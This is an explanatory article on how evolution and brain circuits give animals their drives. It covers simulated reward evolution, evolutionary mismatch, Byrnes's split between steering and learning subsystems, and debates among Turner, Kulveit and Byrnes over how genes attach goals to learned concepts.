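A follow-up study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), added predators and let the prey evolve a reward or penalty for seeing one. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a penalty, which Kanagawa and Doya treat as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a reward for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing each other, so selection under the same threat didn't always produce the same drives. Living in groups may have made individual fear less necessary. In one run, a lineage that grouped and a lineage that fled coexisted for several million steps before the fleeing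 one became more numerous.

Evolution can also weaken a drive. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), researchers set hunger's push towards exploration at 0.6 in robots, and simulated selection lowered it to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19 in three runs. These numbers affect the choice of action directly and are not rewards, so they are only loosely comparable with the weights in the other simulations. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect rewards to become less important. Reward is a narrow source of information, and a mutation may let something else influence learning. If that helps, selection keeps the mutation, and over many generations the species comes to rely less on reward. On this view, reward first identifies what is worth learning, and evolution then produces quicker ways to learn it.

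### When conditions change

Kanagawa and Doya also tried replacing the predators with fixed pits. An agent that touched a pit lost 10 units of energy, and it needed 20 to 30 to reproduce. In all five runs where the agents didn't go extinct, they evolved a positive reward for seeing pits, though Kanagawa and Doya had expected something like fear. They suspect this happened because uneaten food piled up around the pits. Many agents died there, but an agent that stayed away may have found too little to eat.

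In that world the attraction was probably useful. But each agent's reward weights are fixed for life, so if the food moved elsewhere, newborns would keep inheriting an attraction that did only harm, until selection removed it. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that selection favoured under past conditions does harm under new ones.

The usual human example is the taste for sweetness, which is present in newborn babies. In ripe fruit, sweetness is a good sign of sugar, and where food was often scarce, more sugar was usually better. With modern food, either of these relationships can fail. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, yet rats will work for it. Cake does contain sugar, but many people already have more energy than they can use, and the excess contributes to obesity and diabetes. Fullness only partly prevents overeating. Singh and colleagues note that animals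 will eagerly eat food that does nothing obvious for their bodily needs, and that its texture and temperature affect how much they eat.

It is tempting to conclude that proxies for fitness are unreliable, but this one seems to have worked for a very long time, across many climates and diets. In the equation for the optimal reward, the average runs over a distribution of environments $P$, and no supermarket was in the distribution that shaped human taste. The harm to fitness is also less certain than the harm to health, since much of the illness comes after people have had their children. The taste for sugar is better evidence that a proxy can hold across the range of conditions in which selection tested it. That is limited comfort, because selection did nothing to make it hold outside that range, and a sweet taste feels the same on both sides of the boundary. (What this implies for AI systems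 is a separate dispute.)

Mismatch would matter less if animals could revise their rewards within a lifetime. *Continuously evolving rewards in an openended environment* describes simulated entities that can do this. They gave up a behaviour that their reward function had at first favoured but that was harming them, and they responded appropriately to new items in their world. However, whatever guides such revisions could have the same problem.

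### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

Calling a sweet tooth a failure also assumes that someone was trying to reproduce. Selection favoured a drive because ancestors with it left more descendants, whereas a desire belongs to an individual and affects what that individual learns and does. In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, Gómez-Sena argues that organisms act on immediate goals, such as approaching food or protecting offspring, and not on an instruction to reproduce.

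With the best reward function, the agent on the grid received rewards that depended on its hunger and thirst. It had no access to the lifetime total that defined its fitness, which existed only in the experimenters' program. Even drives much closer to reproduction are distinct from fitness. Singh and colleagues class both sex and childhood play as mere predictors of evolutionary success, although sex leads to offspring more directly.

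Humans are a partial exception, because they understand reproduction and many of them want children. But wanting to raise a child is different from wanting as many copies of one's genes as possible. If people generally wanted that, sperm banks would have long waiting lists of donors.

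## How is work divided between the hypothalamus and brainstem and the parts of the brain that learn?

An animal that inherits its drives but has to learn about its surroundings needs brain circuits for both. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes that these circuits are in different parts of the brain. He calls these parts the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits are largely specified by genes, and the Learning Subsystem, which acquires its content during the animal's lifetime.

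The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Byrnes defines these three parts broadly, counting the hippocampus as cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region that matters for reward, as striatum. He divides most of the amygdala, best known for its role in fear, between the cortex and striatum. Defined this way, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

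### What "learning from scratch" means

Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, holds that the whole Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning. He compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. The hippocampus is perhaps an easier example, because recalling memories is very useful but a newborn has hardly any to recall. Byrnes thinks everything in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum is a kind of memory in this sense.

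Genes still specify the cortex's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age, so the cortex isn't a blank slate. What it learns also doesn't all have to come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird could learn to sing the song by trial and error, and we would still rightly call the song innate.

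If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does must come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, or from learning in the womb. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and begins to do so gradually over the first year and beyond. But evidence from babies is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. And what a three-month-old can do may already be learned, since a baby that age has been awake for about four million seconds.

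Another of Byrnes's arguments concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. An adult human has about 50 billion of them in the cerebellum, more than half of the brain's neurons. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte (eight billion bits), which is less than a sixth of a bit per cell, so it can't contain a list of their connections. Byrnes infers that the connections are random at the smallest scale. They seem to be random in similar cells in the fruit fly, which are wired differently even in genetically identical flies. Any circuit that receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean.

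This argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex, where only some areas have a layer of such cells. The shortage of bits is also less decisive than it looks, because a short genetic rule can produce a large, orderly pattern without listing every connection. Byrnes relies most on his own experience, which is harder for others to check. He has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding good explanations of other facts about the brain.

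### What passes between the two

The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem reward and error signals, which determine what it learns to do, and other signals that adjust how it learns. The Learning Subsystem sends back commands, along with predictions of what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps or flee. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who describes this exchange in the magazine Asterisk, finds the account persuasive but warns that the details are far from validated.

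The Steering Subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. Mammals process vision in the visual cortex and, separately, in the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Genes could hardly have connected the running circuit to the visual cortex instead, because the visual cortex learns its own categories and genes cannot specify which of its cells will represent a bird.

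### The evidence from cell types

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, offers anatomical support for the division. It draws on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which researchers made by measuring which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouping similar cells into types.

The atlases contain thousands of cell types. The brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus (a relay between the senses and the cortex) and pallidum (a group of structures beneath the striatum) have the greatest variety. Neuroscientists had expected to find a large share of the types in the cortex, where one estimate from 2004 allowed for as many as 1,000. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but their subregions mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations, as do those of the striatum and hippocampus.

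Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as a pair of power laws. If a region has $N$ neurons of $T$ types, then

$$T = a N^{b},$$

where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $b$ measures how quickly variety grows with size. They propose that $b$ is well below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. To take invented values, doubling the number of neurons would multiply the number of types by only 1.07 if $b$ were 0.1, but by 2.3 if $b$ were 1.2.

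Their explanation is that a general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of its existing circuitry, whereas innate behaviours each need specialised circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while the animal isn't breathing in, and a circuit that does this is no use for detecting an itch. Copying would also explain how the human lineage could double the size of its cortex, compared with chimpanzees, in only six million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons only had to divide more, and new cell types didn't have to evolve.

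An exponent above 1 can't hold indefinitely, because it means that larger regions have fewer neurons of each type, and even a specialised circuit needs a few spare ones. But the broad contrast doesn't depend on the exact scaling law, and it fits Byrnes's account well.

The large number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem could also have other explanations. Both regions are made up of small cell groups with different functions, which may require many cell types whether or not any of the circuits learn. Some types may be left over from development, if neurons that formed in different parts of the embryo keep different patterns of gene activity in adulthood. The count also depends on where researchers draw the line between types, especially where cells vary gradually.

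Two particular regions show how far the inference can go. The retina has dozens of cell types in precise, stereotyped circuits, yet it doesn't give the animal any goals. And the thalamus is one of the most varied regions, although Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to help the cortex learn. So the atlases are good evidence that genes specify many separate circuits below the cortex, but much weaker evidence that those circuits teach it. They also can't settle whether the cortex starts out random, because the same few types of cell could be connected in advance in many different patterns. (Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement with him isn't independent support.)

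### What animals do without a cortex

A more direct test is to remove the cortex and see what an animal can still do. Merker (2007) reviews such experiments in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* as part of an argument that the upper brainstem supports consciousness.

Once a rat has recovered from having its cortex removed, a casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with it in an ordinary cage. It stands, climbs, swims, grooms, plays, eats and defends itself. Both sexes can mate with normal partners. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, and cats that lost theirs in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight. But an expert can pick out the rats by their posture and movements. Some skilled movements disappear, parts of mating are missing or clumsy, and maternal care is deficient.

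Electrically stimulating an intact brain gives a matching result. Stimulating the midbrain or the region just above it, which includes the hypothalamus, tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours such as exploring or defending. Stimulating higher or lower levels of the nervous system tends to produce only fragments of behaviour.

The human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, often because of a stroke in the womb. Merker spent a week with five affected families and read more than 26,000 messages between parents and carers. The children had severe motor disabilities, but they smiled, laughed and preferred familiar people and toys, and some learned to use a switch to turn on a toy. These are informal observations, and most such children keep some cortex. Merker doubts that the surviving cortex explains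 their abilities, because it is more often visual than auditory, while the children generally hear better than they see. Morin (2007) replies in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* that none of this behaviour seems to require reflective consciousness. This fairly limits Merker's conclusion about consciousness but doesn't affect the point about anatomy.

Adults who lose the cortex on both sides usually fare much worse, and often enter a vegetative state. Merker proposes that this happens because the damage disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. If he is right, the brainstem comes to depend on the cortex after birth.

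These experiments show that circuits below the cortex can organise eating, mating and defence. They don't isolate the Steering Subsystem, because the operation leaves the striatum and cerebellum in place, and Byrnes assigns both to the Learning Subsystem. He can therefore easily explain why the rats still do as well as intact ones on several learning tests. Merker notes that some of their behaviour depends on the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Living in a cage also requires little use of a world model, and none of these experiments required a rat to set off for distant water, as the elephants of Etosha do.

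The neuroscientist Robert Thompson and his colleagues damaged different structures in rats' brains and looked for those whose loss impaired performance on every one of a varied set of learning tests. These included the basal ganglia, but also the superior colliculus and other parts of the brainstem. This is consistent with Byrnes's account, since learning should fail when the signals that train it stop. But the rats would also fail if the brainstem did some of the learning itself, and damage alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

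### Disputes over the boundary

The hypothalamus changes with experience. Each fight a mouse wins strengthens a connection there, which makes the mouse more aggressive. In rats, repeated and dangerous shortages of salt permanently raise the appetite for it. Byrnes argues that almost any algorithm has variables that change, and that this is different from learning from scratch. The mouse's circuit works like a counter that stores a single number, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions of numbers and would probably work better with more.

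This is a reasonable distinction, although Byrnes admits that there is a grey area in principle. By this distinction, a hypothalamic circuit that stores many separate associations would refute him, but one that merely changes would not. The superior colliculus may be a problem for his view, because it keeps maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned and can correct them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take about eight adjustable numbers, enough to shift and stretch the maps relative to each other, but says he doesn't know the details. If each small part of a map can shift separately, the number is much larger.

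The opposite objection is that the cortex inherits too much to count as learning from scratch. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that sensory areas contain orderly maps that are similar in species whose lineages separated as much as 64 million years ago. Neurons in the visual cortex also respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers sewed shut before the animals could see. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so the cortex probably evolved some built-in ability to detect them.

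Byrnes can explain the maps, since his account allows genes to specify large-scale wiring. The response to edges is harder to explain. He suggests that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth may serve as practice data, which would let the cortex learn about edges before it sees any. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a skill present at birth no longer counts against it. A cortical circuit that did something useful before any activity could have trained it would be clear evidence against the hypothesis. Byrnes has said that a few hardwired connections in an otherwise learning circuit would make the phrase "learning from scratch" wrong but would not change the main lessons he draws from it.

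Many researchers reject the idea as well as the phrase. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms shaped by natural selection, and Byrnes expects most of them to disagree strongly with him about the cortex. Others compare evolution to the training that an artificial network receives before its final task, so that an animal begins life with useful settings already in place. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is closer to Byrnes and agrees that the cortex learns from scratch. George Ellis and Mark Solms are also closer to him, and their book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* divides the brain along a similar line.

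Byrnes originally put the thalamus and the entire telencephalon, the large upper division of the brain that contains the cortex, striatum and pallidum, on the learning side. In 2024 he removed the pallidum, because he now regards parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, and the thalamus, because it does too many other things. This reduced his estimate of the learning share of the human brain from 96% to "more than 90%".

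Byrnes keeps the striatum and amygdala on the learning side, though with weaker evidence than he has for the cortex. He relies on the common embryonic origin of the regions he groups as striatum, and on a distinctive type of neuron he thinks they all contain. A shared cell type suggests that these regions work in a similar way, but it does not suggest that they must learn before they are useful. The amygdala is even harder to classify, because anatomists disagree about where parts of it belong. Byrnes expects minor exceptions, and an innate response that depended on a small group of cells in the amygdala might be one. If much of the striatum turned out to produce useful behaviour without learning, he would have to redraw the boundary again.

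### Why this is not the "reptile brain"

The division resembles the triune brain, a popular story that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. In this story, the brain evolved in three layers, first a reptile brain (the brainstem and basal ganglia), then a limbic system for emotion (the hypothalamus, hippocampus and amygdala), and finally the neocortex for reasoning.

Comparative anatomy contradicts this order. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had a hypothalamus and a pallium, the structure from which the mammalian cortex and hippocampus later evolved. Reptiles have a pallium too. Mammals evolved a cortex with six layers in most places, compared with about three in their ancestors, and living mammals still have gradual transitions between the two kinds. Evolution modified old structures in every lineage rather than adding a new brain on top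 of a reptile's.

Byrnes's division doesn't depend on MacLean's order, because it concerns how circuits get their content, not when they first appeared. MacLean grouped the striatum with the brainstem and the hypothalamus with the hippocampus, but Byrnes separates both pairs. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he traces friendship and a sense of justice to cell groups in the hypothalamus, along with hunger and pain, so he doesn't assign base urges to one part and noble aims to the other.

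Fruit flies have a similar functional division, which is some evidence that it is very old. Signals about smell go both to a structure called the mushroom body, which learns, and to a separate region that produces innate responses. Biologists aren't certain that the mushroom body and the cortex descend from the same ancestral structure. If they don't, similar arrangements evolved twice, which would suggest that the division is useful.

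Byrnes gives the telencephalon's share of brain volume as 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans, and concludes that flexible, intelligent behaviour requires a very large Learning Subsystem. The trend only loosely supports this conclusion, because the telencephalon includes the pallidum, which is not part of the Learning Subsystem, and because a share of volume doesn't show how many neurons an animal has. For example, the telencephalon takes up nearly the same share of the brain in those parrots as in chimpanzees, although the parrots' brains are much smaller.

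## How can genes set goals inside a model that does not exist at birth?

If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, a newborn has no cortical cells that stand for food, spiders or its mother. Within a few years the child has concepts of all three and mostly cares about them in ways that helped its ancestors survive. Something must connect the inherited goals to the learned concepts, although the child's genes haven't changed since conception. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that genes can't make this connection directly. Kulveit and Byrnes each propose a way genes could make it indirectly.

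### Why genes can't point to a concept

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares genes with a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree during training. But before training, the programmer doesn't know which parts of the network will encode the concept, or how, so they can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the system believes there are. Genes face the same difficulty with a brain. Turner's argument has three premises:

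1. People learn concepts such as death or family during their lives, probably in a cortex whose fine wiring starts out random.
2. The place where a concept forms, and the pattern of firing that encodes it, therefore differ between brains in ways that genes can't anticipate.
3. A hardwired circuit can detect a thought only if genes connect it to the cells that encode that thought.

Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. So they can't make people afraid of death by connecting such a circuit to fear. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner and other people's status.

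Turner doesn't deny that genes influence all of these. They build the brain that learns the concepts, much as a programmer shapes a trained network by choosing its learning algorithm and data. Genes can also use the senses directly. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers reward. The argument holds even if some of the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, as long as the locations of the relevant concepts are unpredictable.

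One objection to the second premise is that concepts may form in reliable positions relative to each other, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further on. Turner replies that people blind from birth organise their cortex very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people, so such a circuit isn't necessary for caring about others. Sighted people could still have one, along with other mechanisms that produce the same feeling.

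The third premise is more doubtful. In the discussion beneath Turner's post, one reader suggests that genes could pick out a concept without specifying where the brain stores it. They might encode the rough equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and a circuit could then search the mature brain for the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten. The concept of death could likewise be identified as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The reader uses pictures only to illustrate how a few examples can identify a concept without defining it.

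Turner accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would work in a real brain. Another participant adds that children often have to learn that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, whereas an inborn fear should appear as soon as they grasp the concept. Even without a special circuit, a person who values anything that death would end has a reason to fear it. This is a good reply for death, but a weaker one for concepts closer to the senses, such as trees.

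In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting learned concepts at 4%, then 8%, then 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a way of training an artificial network so that chosen knowledge ends up in a chosen part of it. Nobody knows whether genes do anything similar, but if they do, the second premise is much weaker.

### Using the body's older goals

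Genes build an elephant from a single cell, and its organs reliably develop the right shape in the right place. In a comment on Turner's post, Kulveit argues that this would be impossible without elaborate control circuits that in effect specify goals. Organisms without neurons also find food, avoid danger and reproduce. He concludes that genes had specified many or most evolutionarily important goals before any animal had a brain that learned a complex model of the world.

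When such brains evolved, genes could connect them to the older control systems, whose variables reach the brain through interoception, so genes didn't have to find "food" inside the learned model. The older systems largely determine what hunger is. Genes then fix the brain's expectation of that variable at "not hungry", which Kulveit equates with a fixed prior in active inference. Experience can't revise this expectation, so an animal short of energy can remove the mismatch only by changing the state of its body. The animal learns the rest, including concepts of the things that end hunger and plans for reaching them. Kulveit calls the result an "agenty subpart" because the fixed expectation and the circuitry around it act rather like a small agent with one goal.

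Learned models also influence older brain circuits. When a person recognises a lion, the learned model triggers circuits that release chemicals into the body, and the brain then senses the resulting changes. According to a later review of Turner's post, which treats this process as central, the brain develops its higher-level models partly by learning to predict signals from the body. On this account, the concept of an armed stranger forms with a prediction of fear already attached, so genes don't need a separate way to link the two.

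The review's test is to imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and notice the body's reaction. Turner answered, "Do we... know this?", and his doubt is reasonable. The reaction shows that a learned concept can affect the body, but not how the link arose or that genes can reach abstract concepts this way. Any account in which people learn to associate weapons with danger would predict the same reaction.

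Turner had earlier summarised Kulveit's comment as saying that evolution had a head start on building motivation, because organisms already balanced complex goals before complex brains evolved. Kulveit corrected this, saying that evolution reused the circuits that already specified goals, so it didn't have to locate goals in the learned model at all. It only had to connect the old and new systems at some important variables, many of them interoceptive. This is a stronger claim, because a head start would still leave genes with the problem of finding each concept. Kulveit replaces that problem with the easier one of connecting signals from known places to a learner.

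Kulveit thinks this makes it relatively easy for genes to give people goals such as sex or love for their family. Turner doesn't see how interoception helps with love for family, which he considers one of the easier cases anyway because relatives are usually close enough to see, hear or smell. Hunger has a bodily variable that food restores, but no equally obvious variable in a parent's body tracks whether a child is safe. A baby's cry may well upset the parent's body, but some circuit must first recognise the cry by hearing, which is not a form of interoception.

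The example of the growing elephant has a similar gap. It shows that genes can specify complicated targets without a brain, but not that the brain receives a signal about those targets. A liver can grow to the right size without the animal sensing a deviation or wanting to correct it.

### Learning to predict an innate reaction

Byrnes calls Turner's difficulty a symbol grounding problem, because the concepts in a learned model are like unlabelled symbols that innate circuits cannot read. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), he points out that anyone who says learning will find the right connections must also explain where the learning algorithm gets the signal it needs to indicate when its output is correct. *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* extends the problem to every innate behaviour in animals, since each has to become associated with the right situations.

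*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the signal comes from an innate reaction. Suppose a child sees a spider for the first time as it skitters across the bathroom floor. A detector in the brainstem, probably in or near the superior colliculus, responds to a simple pattern of shape and movement. It triggers a reaction that includes physiological arousal, and the child looks towards the spider. Meanwhile, the child's cortex represents the scene in whatever terms it has learned so far, perhaps as a small dark thing on a white floor.

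A small group of neurons, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives signals from the cortex and learns to anticipate the reaction. He places most of these predictors in the amygdala, the lateral septum (a region deep in the forebrain) or part of the nucleus accumbens. They learn by comparing their output with the reaction that actually occurs. In a simple version of such learning,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i ,$$

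where $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$ from the cortex, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted reaction, $y$ is the actual one and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The rule resembles the one for reward prediction errors, but it concerns a particular reaction, such as arousal, and not reward in general.

In an example with invented values, the reaction has a strength of 1, the learning rate is 0.3, and a single input is fully active whenever the child sees a spider. The predictor's output is 0 at the start of the first encounter, 0.3 at the start of the second, and 0.96 at the start of the tenth.

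By then the child also knows the word "spider". If a parent says there is one behind her, the brainstem detector has nothing to respond to, but her concept of a spider becomes active and activates the predictor. The brainstem can then produce the reaction from the prediction alone, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", so just thinking of a spider can make her heart race. Genes specified the detector, the reaction and the connection from the predictor to the brainstem, while learning determined which cells in the cortex represent spiders and linked them to the predictor.

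Sweet food works the same way, with a different detector. Signals from the tongue arrive at a particular cell group in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, so genes can connect sweetness to reward and salivation. A child expects nothing when she sees her first slice of cake, but by the tenth, the sight of the baker's box may make her mouth water. In Byrnes's wider theory, the brain also learns to predict how rewarding a thought will be, so a plan that leads to cake becomes attractive before she acts on it.

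This arrangement needs relatively few innate instructions. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that thousands of lines of informal computer code could describe the inherited reward circuitry, whereas describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. Marblestone reached a similar idea separately. As he recounts in Asterisk, he proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

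If the child is daydreaming about a birthday party when the detector responds to a spider, the predictor could mistakenly learn to associate parties with alarm. Byrnes proposes that the innate reaction also forces her attention onto what she sees, replacing the daydream with thoughts about the spider. He adds that the predictor learns only while she is attending to her surroundings, so imagining a spider can trigger the reaction without changing the predictor.

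The prediction can also fulfil itself. If predicting fear causes fear, the prediction always seems correct, and a child who is afraid of someone should never get over it. Byrnes addresses this in a sketch of how small children come to trust strangers. An innate detector responds to any adult, familiar or not, and triggers fear unless the predictors predict safety or comfort. They don't predict either for a stranger, so the child is afraid, and the predictors learn to predict fear when that person appears. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, other brainstem circuits end the fear. The predictors then register an error and learn to predict comfort, which overrides the detector at the next meeting. The mechanism therefore needs circuits that can detect when to stop following a prediction, and Byrnes says much less about how those work.

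Byrnes describes the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid in my mind" and is somewhat less sure about the role of attention. The evidence for the detectors is decent but doesn't settle what they do. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness*, a 2012 review of research on primates, links the superior colliculus to the detection of snakes and emotional faces. Neuroscience News reported in 2017 that infants show stress reactions to spiders and snakes they have never encountered, as his account predicts.

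However, another commenter on Turner's post says recent research has moved away from inborn fear and towards an inborn tendency to look at shapes like those of spiders and snakes. Children would then be more likely to learn to fear these animals because they notice them more. A child who had seen ten spiders without anything bad happening would be interested in them, but would not be afraid until something else, such as a parent's scream, caused the fear.

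The detector and the predictor may also be less separate than described above. The predictor could start with some hardwired connections, so that it works crudely from the beginning and improves with experience, a possibility raised in a discussion under Byrnes's post on the short-term predictor. The fruit fly may have such a predictor, since some output neurons of its mushroom body receive signals that appear to bypass the random mixing of inputs.

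### Chicks and faces

Filial imprinting allows a better test of these ideas than human fears do, because a chick can walk soon after hatching and experimenters can control everything it has seen. During a sensitive period, a young bird learns an object's characteristics just by being exposed to it, and afterwards recognises and approaches it (McCabe, 2019, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*). The object is usually a parent, but in the laboratory it can be a plastic cylinder or a computer display. As little as 15 minutes of exposure is enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*.

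Byrnes proposes that goslings imprint using a predictor dedicated to recognising their mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, responds to anything that roughly resembles a mother. Each response trains the predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. After this period, the error signal is permanently zero, so the predictor stops learning. Innate circuits then reward the gosling for staying near the object that the predictor recognises. Byrnes offers this account as an exercise and says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

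The evidence supports a crude inherited template. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists features that attract inexperienced chicks, including the colour red (prominent on the heads of adult birds), objects that move by themselves and face-like patterns. Chicks also develop a stronger preference for an imprinted object if it is a kind they approach spontaneously. A detector that gives a stronger teaching signal for better matches could explain this, but so could, equally well, a template that only directs attention, since chicks can learn more about an object when they look at it for longer. Experimenters could separate these explanations by equalising how long the chicks look at each object.

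Researchers can't assume that any plausible cue is part of the template. For example, *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects in visually naïve chicks* reports a negative result for slow movement. Even for the well-known preference for a hen's head, the early evidence was rather indirect. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* describes early experiments in which chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. The researchers inferred that the head was what mattered, but a failure to find a difference is weak support for that. Later studies found that chicks are drawn to face-like patterns and animal movement even when the face is human or the walk is a cat's, so the template is not specific to hens.

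Two findings fit Byrnes's sketch less well. McCabe describes inborn preferences as helping to maintain and modify the bond as well as form it, which suggests that the template still has an influence after the sensitive period. Brain research also links the chicks' inborn preference for certain kinds of motion to activity in the lateral septum, one of the places where Byrnes puts learned predictors. The septum may only receive the result of a calculation made in the tectum. But if the septum itself detects the motion before the chick has learned anything, Byrnes has put the boundary between innate and learned circuits in the wrong place.

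Human babies seem to have a similar bias. In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that one mechanism, present at birth, turns a baby towards face-like patterns, and that another then learns about the faces the baby sees. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* compares chicks with human newborns and sets out the claim that the preference doesn't depend on rapid early learning and may be common to many vertebrates. Chicks are useful here because experimenters can test them before they have seen any face, whereas most babies have seen several before they are tested. The bias gives babies faces to learn from, but something else must make them value one particular person more than others.

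One commenter on Turner's post treats imprinting as proof that evolution solved the problem of inaccessible concepts. In the proposed mechanism, "proxy matching", a simple innate circuit stands in for a concept until the brain learns the real one, which then takes over. Turner replies that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, which were never inaccessible. He is right about the innate template, but the chick ends up following one particular hen, whose appearance no gene could have specified. Imprinting is therefore a clear case of an inherited goal attaching to something learned. It is much weaker evidence about abstract concepts, because nobody has suggested an equally simple template for the concept of being cheated.

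### Where the accounts differ

Turner, Kulveit and Byrnes agree on more than their exchanges suggest. None of them thinks that genes encode the location of a learned concept in the brain, and Turner himself expects genes to guide people's values through indirect mechanisms. The three disagree about what these mechanisms are and how much they can influence.

Kulveit relies mainly on signals from inside the body, while Byrnes also gives a large role to detectors for sights, sounds and smells. Hunger fits Kulveit's account because detectors for the outside world can't measure the body's stored energy. An imprinting chick, however, will follow a plastic cylinder that has never fed it, which fits Byrnes's account. Kulveit could reply that being near the cylinder calms some internal state. If so, blocking that internal change without impairing the chick's sight should prevent imprinting, whereas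 Byrnes's sketch gives no reason to expect this. If the chick still imprinted, that would only limit Kulveit's account, since he doesn't claim that every goal is interoceptive.

Byrnes and Kulveit also differ about how thoughts come to affect the body. Byrnes proposes separate predictors for particular reactions, so a person with damage to one should still know that spiders can bite, but their heart wouldn't race at the thought. If predictions about the body are instead part of one general model, as Kulveit suggests, knowledge and reaction should be harder to separate.

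A genetic variant whose only effect was to change how people think about power would be evidence against Turner's view. The commenter who suggested looking for one admits that it would be hard to show that the variant had no other effects. Someone replied that we would still need to know how the gene changed people's thinking.

Each account also implies its own kinds of mistake. In Byrnes's account, the spider detector may respond to a centipede or a harmless spider, and may miss an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. The predictor can also generalise too far, so that a child fears the whole basement. In Kulveit's, a drug can remove hunger without supplying food, and nausea from an infection can put someone off whatever they ate last. If Turner is right that people develop most of their values from simple rewards and their own experience, an unusual childhood could produce unusual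 values even in someone whose inherited circuits work normally.

Learned concepts also keep changing after a goal is attached to them. A reader of Byrnes's post on symbol grounding points out that a parent still loves a child who no longer looks like a baby, so a predictor for "my child" has to keep learning. The way the parent represents people changes too. If the predictor stopped learning, like the one in Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, it would gradually fail to recognise its target. To keep learning, it would need a reliable training signal. The original detector would probably not provide one, because a circuit crude enough to accept a boot as a gosling's mother could later train the gosling to follow another boot.

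## How can bodily needs be turned into reward for a learner?

The sweetness detector in Byrnes's account would respond to cake whether a child was starving or full. For the cake to be worth more to her when she is hungry, its reward has to depend on the state of her body as well as the signal from her tongue. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed the classic explanation in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his drive-reduction theory, a bodily need produces a drive, and an outcome is rewarding because it reduces that drive. On this theory, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food because eating makes it less hungry. This was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings didn't fit it.

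### Findings that troubled Hull's theory

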